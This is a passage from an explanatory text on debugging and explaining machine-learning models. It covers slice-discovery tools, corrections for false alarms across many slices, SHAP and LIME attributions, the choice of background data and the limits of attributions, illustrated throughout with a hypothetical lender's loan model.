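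Divisi displays the results as a table of rules, with small charts of each slice's size and error rate. The analyst can adjust how strongly the ranking favors slices with a high error rate, a large share of all errors, or a simple rule. Clicking on a condition switches it off and updates the figures. For the lender's slice, switching off "applied by phone" would lower the error rate from 25% to 9.2%, and switching off "self-employed" would lower it to 7.6%.

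Sivaraman and colleagues also tried this on a dataset of language-model prompts, each with two responses labeled for safety. When a prompt contained words about both laws and law-enforcement staff, both responses were unsafe 84% of the time. The rate fell to 52% without the condition on enforcement staff, but only to 80% without the condition on laws, so the laws condition added little to the rule.

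Slices in such a list often overlap, so ten rules may describe almost the same cases. Divisi draws a t-SNE map of the data and outlines the cases in each selected slice to show the overlap. The distortions of t-SNE matter less here because the rule, not the map, determines which cases belong to a slice.

Sivaraman and colleagues gave 13 data scientists a survey of about 130,000 airline passengers and a model that predicted the passengers' satisfaction. Four participants had expected delays to be a major cause of dissatisfaction, but delays seldom appeared in the rules Divisi returned. Nine participants used the map, and six of them discarded slices that covered nearly the same passengers. Five participants wondered whether a condition was in a rule only by chance or because of a misleading correlation, and the interface gave them no way to test this. The study did not measure whether the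 participants' conclusions were correct.

### Clustering images and text

The lender's scanned payslips and letters have no columns such as "handwritten" or "badly lit". Labelling every document would be expensive, and the analyst would have to guess in advance which properties matter. Slice discovery algorithms instead group cases by their representations in a neural network.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested Domino and PlaneSpot, then two of the best-performing algorithms, in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. Both use a mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points. Fitting it starts from a guess at where the clouds are, then alternates between estimating how likely each case is to belong to each cloud and adjusting the clouds to fit those estimates, until little changes.

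An ordinary mixture model would group similar images using only their representations. Domino also uses each image's label and the model's prediction, so images tend to share a group if they look alike and the model made the same mistake on them. It returns the groups in which predictions and labels differ most. In Johnson and colleagues' study, Domino's representations came from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions.

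PlaneSpot groups cases using the model's internal representations and its confidence in each prediction. It ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A group with 50 errors in 100 cases scores 25, so it ranks above one with 30 errors in 40 cases, which scores 22.5.

Each choice of representation has a weakness. *AttributionScanner* (2024) warns that Domino's slices can become less meaningful when the images differ greatly from those its vision-language model was trained on, as scanned payslips well might. PlaneSpot avoids this problem but may be unable to group documents by a property that the lender's model does not use.

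Neither algorithm identifies what the cases in a group have in common. The analyst has to look at them and form a hypothesis, such as "the model fails on handwritten letters", before the lender can do anything about the failures.

### How often people describe the weakness correctly

Johnson and colleagues tested this step with 15 computer science students who had some experience of machine learning. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran both algorithms on photographs of five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they drew random sets of photographs from the model's errors. They used four slices per object from each algorithm and from the baseline, for a total of 60.

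Each student saw 20 photographs from each of 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced the slices. For each slice, the student wrote a hypothesis describing a group on which the model did badly, and marked the photographs that fitted the description. Each slice was shown to three students, which gave 180 hypotheses in total.

The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the rest. A hypothesis counted as correct if the performance gap was at least 0.2.

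| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Average number of the 20 photographs that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. The percentages have standard errors of seven or eight points, so PlaneSpot's lead over the baseline could be due to chance. Students also found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe.

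The number of photographs that fitted a hypothesis had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06) or with the size of the gap (0.08). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Earlier researchers had often judged such algorithms by whether people could describe the slices, which these results suggest is a poor test.

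The students also often disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three gave different descriptions for 30%. One slice they agreed on showed broccoli on pizza.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that coherent slices mislead because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose the lender's letter-reading model misreads 200 of 2,000 letters, and 400 of the letters are handwritten. If it misreads 40 of the handwritten ones, its error rate on handwriting is 10%, the same as on all letters. But an algorithm that groups letters by both appearance and error may put 20 of those 40 in one group and the 360 handwritten letters that the model read correctly in other groups. The analyst sees a group of handwritten letters that were all misread, and wrongly concludes that the model has particular trouble with handwriting.

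The study's exact percentages depend on how the researchers found matching photographs. They ranked photographs by CLIP's measure of similarity to the description and checked the closest ones by hand. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views higher. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in 58% of all broccoli photographs. To allow for this, the researchers compared each group with photographs of the same object that CLIP had also selected. When they compared each group with all photographs of the object instead, fewer hypotheses counted as correct, but the main findings held.

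Domino's lead may be partly due to this method, since the same CLIP model helped form its slices and find the test photographs. The 136 hypotheses also came from only 15 people, so they carry less information than 136 independent answers would. The finding that people can describe a slice easily and still be wrong has stronger support than the ranking of the algorithms.

### Testing a description in the same tool

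Some students in the study wanted to try their descriptions on other photographs. Engineers who can do this at work don't always do so. Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven machine-learning engineers at a technology company for *VibE* and found that they seldom checked a hypothesis about errors before changing the model or the data. Collecting examples by hand was slow, and one engineer reported spending one to two hours picking out images with particular facial features.

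VibE groups images by their CLIP representations and lists the groups by performance, with sample images and a short summary written by a language model. To suggest causes, it also gives the language model captions of the ten worst and ten best images in a group and prompts it to list the differences. The analyst can then type a phrase such as "fruit in market" to search the whole dataset for matching images, including those the model being analyzed handled well.

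VibE compares groups with histograms and 95% bootstrap intervals. To compute a bootstrap interval, it draws many random samples from the group's cases, with repeats allowed, and records how much the average varies. If the intervals of two groups don't overlap, VibE reports a significant difference. This rule is cautious for a single comparison, because two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. But it doesn't correct for the higher chance of a false positive when an analyst picks the worst of 50 groups.

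One engineer used VibE to study a model that draws boxes around objects. The worst of 50 groups contained 109 images, and 77 of them matched "fruit in market". The model did not do significantly worse on the other 32 than on the dataset as a whole. The engineer looked at the images and found that the labels were inconsistent, sometimes marking each banana and sometimes the whole pile. The problem was at least partly in the labels, so adding more fruit photographs labeled the same way would not have fixed it.

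*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for the same kind of model, called an object detector. The tool represents each detection by its box and a wider area around it, because the surroundings often explain a mistake. In one example, the detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the wider area showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. VISLIX groups errors with similar representations and leaves out isolated ones.

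Each slice appears as a card with three keywords and as a dense patch on a map. Selecting a slice shows its photographs, the detector's precision and recall, and an explanation written by a language model. The analyst can also draw around any area of the map to make a new slice. One expert noticed a dense patch that the algorithm had not grouped and found that it contained photographs of people with horses. The detector's precision on those photographs was 0.32, compared with 0.61 calculated from its overall figures.

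Another expert wondered whether snow made cars harder to detect. A text search found 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars, and VISLIX reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which imply only 3 correct detections. The same detector found 78% of cars across all the test photographs.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the search covers only the model's errors. VISLIX adds correct detections afterwards if they are close enough to the errors on its map of representations. It sets the distance limit by how close the errors are to each other, so a car that the model detected easily in snow may be too far from them to be included. To find out whether snow is a problem, the analyst would need all the photographs with snow, including those with no errors.

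*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to collect such a group. The analyst writes a criterion, such as "the letter is handwritten" in the lender's case, and a language model labels each case in the dataset by whether it meets the criterion. The analyst should check some of these labels by hand. The resulting group includes letters that the lender's model read correctly. VibE's search also covers correct cases, but it uses CLIP, which handles numbers and negatives such as "not wearing hat" poorly, so some comparison groups are hard to find that way.

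The written explanations in these tools need checking too. For one slice of a dog detector's data, the explanation VISLIX generated was that the model mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues thought it more likely that the detector had found only part of each dog or that towels and pillows had hidden the rest. Two of the six experts who tried the tool found its explanations superficial.

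Johnson and colleagues had measured how often users reached correct conclusions, but neither of these teams did. VibE's evaluation had six participants, all engineers, and five of them formed hypotheses from the automatic summaries. Yan and colleagues did test their experts' findings indirectly. They took eight weak slices that the experts had found in a person detector, selected similar training photographs and trained the model a little longer on those. Its average precision, a combined measure of precision and recall, rose from 0.754 to between 0.785 and 0.788. The same amount of extra training on the original data lowered it to 0.727. This suggests that the experts had found something the model could learn, but Yan and colleagues didn't compare these results with training on an equally concentrated set of photographs chosen at random.

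### Checking the loan slice on new cases

A rule defines the lender's slice of self-employed phone applicants, so the slice includes every borrower who fits, whether the model was right or wrong about them. But the analyst found the rule by searching these same 10,000 cases for errors, so a fair test needs new cases. Suppose more loans have since reached the twelve-month mark, including 100 to self-employed borrowers who applied by phone, and the model was wrong about 10 of those 100.

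The new error rate is 10%, but 100 cases leave a good deal of uncertainty. A 95% Wilson interval contains every true error rate *r* that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*). Solving for *r* gives the two ends of the interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.10, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. It includes the overall error rate of 7%, so the new cases don't confirm the weakness. They don't rule it out either, since the true rate could be twice the overall rate. If the error rate stayed at 10%, the analyst would need about 280 new cases for the interval to exclude 7%.

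The interval also excludes the original 25%, and bad luck in the first sample is unlikely to explain the difference. If the true rate were 7%, a slice of 200 borrowers would have about 14 errors. Even the worst of 1,000 such slices would have about 27, far fewer than the 50 in the original slice. More likely, something changed between the two samples. For example, call-centre staff may have been leaving the debts field blank and then stopped. The analyst can look for signs of this in the 50 original applications that the model got wrong.

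### False alarms from searching many slices

Smaller gaps are much more likely to be due to chance. Suppose the analyst tests 1,000 slices at the 5% level, and the model is no worse on any of them than on borrowers in general. Each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the analyst should expect about 50 of them.

A slice can have a high error rate by chance and still look convincing. If 1,000 slices each have 100 borrowers and a true error rate of 7%, about four of them will have 15 or more errors, which is more than twice the true rate. Because slices overlap, the same errors may also appear in several of them, making one chance result look like a repeated pattern.

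*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), the paper on Slice Finder, warns that when a program searches many slices, some will look bad by chance. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely with SliceLine, because it returns a short list of fairly large slices that people then inspect. SliceLine's size penalty helps, but less as α rises. A slice of 100 borrowers with 15 errors scores −3.9 when α is 0.95 and stays off the list, but it scores 0.14 when α is 0.99 and could appear. A short list gives little protection, because it contains the most extreme results of the search. Inspection may not help much either, because the students in Johnson and colleagues' study easily described weaknesses that weren't there.

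The Bonferroni method, the simplest correction for running many tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,000 slices, a 5% level becomes 0.005%. A slice of 100 borrowers would then need 20 errors to count as weak, instead of the 12 required by a single test at the 5% level. The worst COMPAS slice would still count as weak even after a million tests, because its false-positive rate was 7.1 standard errors above the overall rate and about 5.5 would be enough.

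Bonferroni makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses some real weaknesses. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags. It sorts the *m* slices by *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the slice were no different. It then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and flags the first *k* slices. If it flags 60, the analyst can expect about three of them to be false alarms. This is often acceptable when the next step is only to read some applications.

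The analyst can also set aside part of the data before searching. Divisi does this automatically, finding slices in one part and displaying their error rates in the other. This suits the lender, which would otherwise wait a year for new labels. The slices are smaller, though, since an even split would leave only about 100 self-employed phone applicants in each half. An analyst who then tests 50 slices on the second half should still expect two or three false alarms at the 5% level, so it helps to choose a few slices before testing.

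New data can show that the model does badly on a slice without showing that the slice's description is right. Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools retrieve cases similar to those that suggested a hypothesis, and they propose looking for cases that contradict it. For the lender, those include the 150 self-employed phone applicants in the original data whom the model got right. Suppose the debts field is blank in 45 of the 50 wrong cases but in only 10 of the 150 right ones. The blank field would then describe the problem better than self-employment or applying by phone. The analyst could test this on salaried borrowers who applied online and also left the field blank. If the model does equally badly on them, the lender should fix the form.

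## Explaining one prediction by the contribution of each input

A score of 0.27 puts an applicant well above most of the lender's borrowers. A loan officer who must justify a decision on the application needs to know which details raised the score and by how much. The most common feature attribution, the Shapley value, comes from a 1953 game theory paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a group's earnings among its members.

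### Dividing a score between inputs

Suppose a loan model uses only income and debt. For one applicant, it predicts a risk of 0.10 given neither input, 0.20 given income alone, 0.15 given debt alone and 0.40 given both.

How much income adds to the risk depends on whether it enters before or after debt. If income comes first, it raises the risk by 0.10, from 0.10 to 0.20. If it comes second, it raises the risk by 0.25, from 0.15 to 0.40. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.175. Debt adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.125. The two values sum to 0.30, which equals the total rise from 0.10 to 0.40.

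For a model with *M* inputs, the value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the predicted risk with only those inputs known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, both fractions are ½.

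In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the method and software that made Shapley values popular for explaining models. They justify the formula by three conditions. The values must add up to the difference between the score and the starting value. An input that is missing from the case must get zero. If a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, that input's value must not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three conditions, but the proof starts from a given *v*(*S*), which people define in different ways.

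The formula also hides interactions. In the example, income alone adds 0.10 and debt alone adds 0.05. The other 0.15 appears only when both are known, and the formula gives half of it to each input. A different model, in which income always adds 0.175 and debt always adds 0.125, would have the same Shapley values. But if the analyst replaced this applicant's debt with other borrowers' debts, the score would fall to 0.20 on average in the first model and only to 0.275 in the second.

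### How SHAP and LIME estimate contributions

The lender's model needs a value for every input, so SHAP can't leave debt blank. It fills in unknown inputs from background data, usually a sample of past cases. To estimate the risk with only income known, it keeps the applicant's income, copies the other inputs from each background borrower in turn, runs the model on each combination and averages the results. With no inputs known, this gives the model's average output over the background data, which is the starting value.

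Ten inputs form 1,024 sets. With 100 background borrowers, an exact calculation would take about 102,400 runs of the model for one applicant. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version for any type of model, can use a sample of the sets instead. It fits a linear regression with one term per input and gives a set of *s* inputs the weight

(*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*) ]

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of sets of that size. With ten inputs, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the fit to pass through the starting value and the actual score. If the regression includes every set, its coefficients are the Shapley values. For tree models such as the lender's, a variant called TreeSHAP is much faster because it works through the branches of the trees.

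*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a slightly older method. To explain the lender's model's prediction for a letter, LIME would make thousands of copies with random words removed and run the model on each. A copy at distance *D* from the original gets the weight exp(−*D*² / σ²), where σ controls how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows. LIME then picks a small number of words and uses them to fit a weighted linear model to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

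In the small loan model, the choice of weights changes the explanation. Suppose LIME gives the complete application a weight of 1, each version with one input missing ½, and the version with both missing ¼. Its best linear fit then assigns 0.20 to income and 0.15 to debt, and predicts a score of 0.383 for the applicant instead of the model's 0.40. Kernel SHAP, fitted to the same four outputs, assigns 0.175 and 0.125 and matches the score exactly. Both calculations are correct, but LIME's result depends on σ, which the user has to choose.

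Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. Using LIME, they found that some predictions relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier would probably do much worse on posts from other sources, a problem that its accuracy did not reveal.

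"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also describes where the method fails. If the model is highly nonlinear near the case, no linear model will fit well, so the paper suggests measuring the fit and reporting it with the explanation. Some behaviour also can't be explained by the presence or absence of the parts that LIME removes. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", hiding patches of a photograph won't reveal that the tone is the reason.

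### Reading the plots

SHAP's *waterfall plot* displays one prediction, starting at the bottom with the average output over the background data. Each row then moves the total right with a red bar or left with a blue one, until the top row reaches the model's output for the case. SHAP sorts the rows with the largest contributions at the top, and groups the smallest at the bottom if there are too many.

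For XGBoost gradient-boosting models, the axis shows log-odds by default, not probabilities. Here is how the plot might look for the applicant with a score of 0.27, from the bottom up. The last column adds probabilities, which the plot does not show.

| Row | Contribution (log-odds) | Running total | Total as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −3.6 | 2.7% |
| Income | −0.2 | −3.8 | 2.2% |
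| Size of loan | +0.5 | −3.3 | 3.6% |
| Existing debts | +0.8 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Missed payments | +1.5 | −1.0 | 27% |

The final −1.0 means a 27% chance of default, though a newcomer may read it as low or even negative risk. A bar of +1.5 multiplies the odds of default by about 4.5 wherever it appears, but the resulting change in probability depends on where the bar starts. In the top row, it raises the probability by 19 percentage points. Added directly to the starting value, it would raise it by only 8, from 2.7% to 10.9%.

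The starting value causes confusion too. The lender's average score is about 11%, but a starting value of −3.6 corresponds to 2.7%. Both figures are correct. The starting value is an average of log-odds, and it is low because most of the lender's borrowers have scores close to zero, which correspond to very negative log-odds. The analyst can have SHAP explain probabilities instead. The bars then add up in percentage points, but the order of the inputs may change.

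A force plot puts the same contributions on a single horizontal line. Red segments on the left show contributions that raise the model's output, blue segments on the right show those that lower it, and the two meet at the output. An option in SHAP converts the axis labels from log-odds to probabilities. The segments keep their lengths, so equal lengths no longer represent equal changes in probability.

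A summary plot, also called a beeswarm plot, shows many cases together. Each input has a row, with one dot for each case. A dot's horizontal position shows the input's contribution, and its colour shows the input's value, from blue for low to red for high. In the lender's plot, the income row would have red dots on the left, because a high income lowers the score. In a waterfall plot, by contrast, red always means that the input raised the score.

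The rows are usually ordered by the average size of their contributions, ignoring sign, so an input that strongly affects the predictions for only a few people can appear near the bottom. If living abroad added 2.0 to the log-odds of 90 borrowers and nothing to the other 9,910, its average would be 0.018.

A dependence plot has a dot for each borrower, with the value of one input on the horizontal axis and that input's contribution on the vertical axis. If borrowers with two missed payments have contributions anywhere from 0.4 to 1.5, the effect of missed payments must depend on something else. The analyst can look for it by colouring the dots by another input, such as debts. This is the best of the four plots for spotting interactions that don't show up in the explanation of a single prediction.

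### Grouping many explanations

A summary plot breaks each applicant's explanation into separate dots, so it doesn't show which contributions occur together. Working with data scientists at a retail finance company, Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2018) built SUBPLEX, a tool that groups applicants by their whole explanation. Two applicants are grouped together when the same inputs drove their scores, even if they have little else in common.

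The tool compresses the attributions with PCA and sorts them into clusters. One view maps every applicant's explanation as a point, and another shows each input's average contribution in each cluster. The analyst can draw around points on the map to make a new group, then export it to the notebook where the model was built.

Chan and colleagues tried it on a neural network trained on 6,600 credit applications with 37 inputs. An expert found one group of applicants whose predictions depended most on recent credit inquiries and overdue accounts, another whose predictions depended on the age of their accounts, and a third whose predictions depended on an outside risk estimate. In two more groups, predictions depended on whether the applicant had ever fallen behind on payments. In another group, no input had a large attribution. The expert later added random inputs to the data and retrained the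 model. These inputs got relatively high attributions mainly for applicants whose predictions had no clear explanation, so the expert advised caution about decisions on unusual applicants.

The map's projection deliberately shrinks distances within clusters by 30%, which makes the groups look more distinct than they are. Chan and colleagues interviewed five other data scientists, some of whom asked where the axes were and what the positions meant. The study did not measure whether the tool led anyone to correct conclusions. Clustering also can't correct a poor explanation, and any error the attribution method makes consistently will look like a pattern.

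### The choice of background data

An attribution is always a comparison with the background. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that the contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − average of *x*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is the input's weight in the model. Suppose each extra £1,000 of income lowers the score by 0.01. Compared with borrowers who earn £35,000 on average, an applicant's income of £31,000 adds 0.04 to the score. Compared with borrowers who earn £25,000 on average, the same income subtracts 0.06. The model and the applicant are the same, but the bar changes colour.

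Some versions of SHAP use a single reference case instead of a sample. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tables rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result. People can also choose the background data to mislead. *RelShap* (2026) cites work by Laberge and co-authors in which manipulating this data substantially distorted the explanations, so an auditor should ask to see it as well as the plot.

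Even when the background cases are sampled at random, the choice of sample can change which input appears most important. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions of the same models five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background cases. On a credit dataset with 45,000 borrowers, the most important input for a neural network differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the top input stayed the same in 96–97% of runs. The contributions usually changed only slightly, but a slight change is enough to reorder inputs with similar contributions. Explanations could be unstable even for predictions made with high confidence.

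Hwang and colleagues note that the background may not account for all of the variation, because their software did not fully control a second source of randomness, the sampling of input sets. Replacing the background sample with a few typical cases made the results more stable but moved them away from the full-background result. For a decision tree, the top three inputs differed from that result by more than a randomised benchmark in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples. Running SHAP several times and reporting the spread is a better remedy, but it takes a lot of computing time. On the credit data, a single run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

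### Correlated inputs and causes

Mixing one applicant's income with another's debts can produce an unrealistic applicant, such as someone with an income of £31,000 and a mortgage of £1.5 million. The training data contains no such case, and the model's output for it may be meaningless, but SHAP still includes that output in the average.

The alternative is to average only over realistic cases, such as borrowers who do earn about £31,000. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the first approach marginal and this one conditional, and note that the two agree in general only if the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional average but often estimate it as if the inputs were independent, which gives the marginal average.

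The conditional approach can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only income, and postcode predicts income perfectly. Knowing either one then fixes the score, so income and postcode each get half the credit. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses postcode. The marginal approach gives postcode zero credit, which better reflects what the model uses. *RelShap* aims for a compromise, filling in missing inputs only with combinations that respect relationships found in the data. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the usual definitions of *v*(*S*) make SHAP scores misleading, and it proposes scores based on a new definition.

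Correlation also makes rankings unstable when the lender retrains its model. If income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no single ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Lenders in the United States must tell applicants why they refused them credit, and the stated reason could depend on the random seed used in training.

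Their result concerns the average importance of an input over all cases. They recommend averaging it over at least 25 retrained models, which gives interchangeable inputs nearly equal importance. This helps show which inputs matter in the data. It is less useful to the loan officer, because the lender scored the applicant with one model, and an average over 25 may not describe that one.

None of these methods can identify causes without strong further assumptions, as Sarpong and Commey stress. For example, a job loss might lead a borrower both to miss payments and, later, to default. If the lender deleted the missed payments from the file, the score would fall, but the borrower would be just as likely to default.

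### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs. Almost all thought it made no sense to compare the numbers themselves, since LIME's coefficients and Shapley values measure different things.

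Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both. If SHAP's top three inputs are missed payments, debts and loan size, and LIME's are debts, missed payments and income, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is zero.

One study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about large regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods had almost no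 correlation pixel by pixel (0.001), so their heatmaps of the same prediction can differ.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. In the linear example above, the gradient for income is negative, since more income lowers the score. The Shapley value for income is positive against a background of richer borrowers, since this applicant earns less than they do. An officer who saw only the two signs would think one method was wrong. The gradient methods in the study split into two groups in a similar way. Plain gradients and their smoothed version gave similar results, as did the two methods that multiply gradients by the input or by its distance from a baseline.

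In practice, people seldom settle disagreements this way. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, who chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. Participants often said they chose a method because it had better theory or a newer paper behind it, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had faced the problem in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues also cite research by Kaur and co-authors in which data scientists misunderstood the tools.

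*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. That would help people who read the explanations, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since two methods can make the same mistake.

### What attributions can't reveal about nearby cases

An applicant whose income has a large positive bar will probably conclude that earning more would lower the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

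The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the score minus the average score over the background. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients.

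The reason is easiest to see with a single input. Suppose two models use only income, both give a score of 0.27 to someone who earns £31,000, and both average 0.10 over the background. By completeness, the attribution is 0.27 − 0.10 = 0.17 in each case. But as income rises from £28,000 to £34,000, the first model's score may fall while the second's rises, and the applicant can't tell from 0.17 which model the lender is using. An attribution of zero also means only that the score equals the average, and the score may still change steeply with income.

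The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input can vary around the applicant's value, and some of the background data lies outside the range of interest. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Many neural networks meet this condition. Then for any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour,

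specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's lowest rates of correct answers for the two kinds of behaviour across all such models. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule can guarantee a better combination.

The theorem doesn't apply to models known to be linear, and most attribution methods describe those correctly. The income example works just as well for boosted trees like the lender's, although the theorem as stated doesn't quite fit them because their output changes in steps rather than along sloping lines. A more serious objection is that the worst case may be rare. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether each method could tell if raising an input would raise the output, or if the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP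 and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The theorem also applies outside lending. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and co-authors, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on a trial's estimated benefit. The theorem shows that a value near zero does not imply this. An analyst who wants to know what happens when income changes should change the income and run the model again.

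### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), arguing that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. If a simple explanation matches the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person affected doesn't know which group they are in.

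Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. In her main example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, and anyone could check the rules by hand. She proposes that nobody should use an unreadable model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well.

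The usual reply is that sometimes no simple model performs as well as a complex one. Lundberg and Lee agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but they point out that large modern datasets often favour complex models. This is a good argument for using complex models on the lender's scans and letters. For the lender's table of loan applications, Rudin proposes that whoever wants a complex model should have to compare it with a simple one.

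Ribeiro and colleagues had already argued that readability is a matter of degree, since nobody can follow a linear model with hundreds of important inputs. They also wanted a method that could explain any model, so that people could compare different types and keep using the same tool when better models came along. Their newsgroup example supports a less demanding use of explanations than the one Rudin attacks. A rough explanation that points to the word "Posting" is enough for a developer to start looking for faults, but an applicant who wants to know why they were refused needs a more complete account of the model.

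Rudin's 90% argument applies more directly to LIME than to SHAP, whose values always add up to the exact score. But the two income models above show that an exact sum guarantees little. With a generalized additive model, the applicant could see whether the income curve rises or falls at £31,000.

Readable models have limits too. Caraker and colleagues show that the lasso, a common way of fitting short linear models, can put all the weight on one of two correlated inputs and none on the other. The lender could retrain such a model and find that debt had replaced income as the reason for a refusal. The new reason would accurately describe the new model, but neither model would show that low income or high debt causes people to default.

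## Changing an input to see how the prediction moves

A loan officer can find out how income affects an applicant's score by changing the income on the application and running the model again. With every other input held fixed, the applicant who earns £31,000 and has a score of 0.27 might get these results:

| Income entered | £25,000 | £31,000 | £39,000 | £47,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

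A line through these points is the applicant's individual curve for income. A Shapley value gives income a single number, but the curve shows which way the score moves and where it moves fastest. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced plots of many such curves under the name "individual conditional expectation", or ICE. For case *i*, the curve is

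ICEᵢ(*v*) = *f*(*x*ᵢ with the chosen input set to *v*)

The average of these curves over all *N* cases is the partial dependence curve, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001:

PD(*v*) = (1 / *N*) Σᵢ ICEᵢ(*v*)

### Opposite curves that average to a flat line

Suppose the lender's model also uses the length of the loan. For applicant A, who has money to spare, a longer loan leaves more time for something to go wrong, but for applicant B, who is on a tight budget, it lowers the monthly payment.

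| Length of loan | Score for A | Score for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 years | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 years | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

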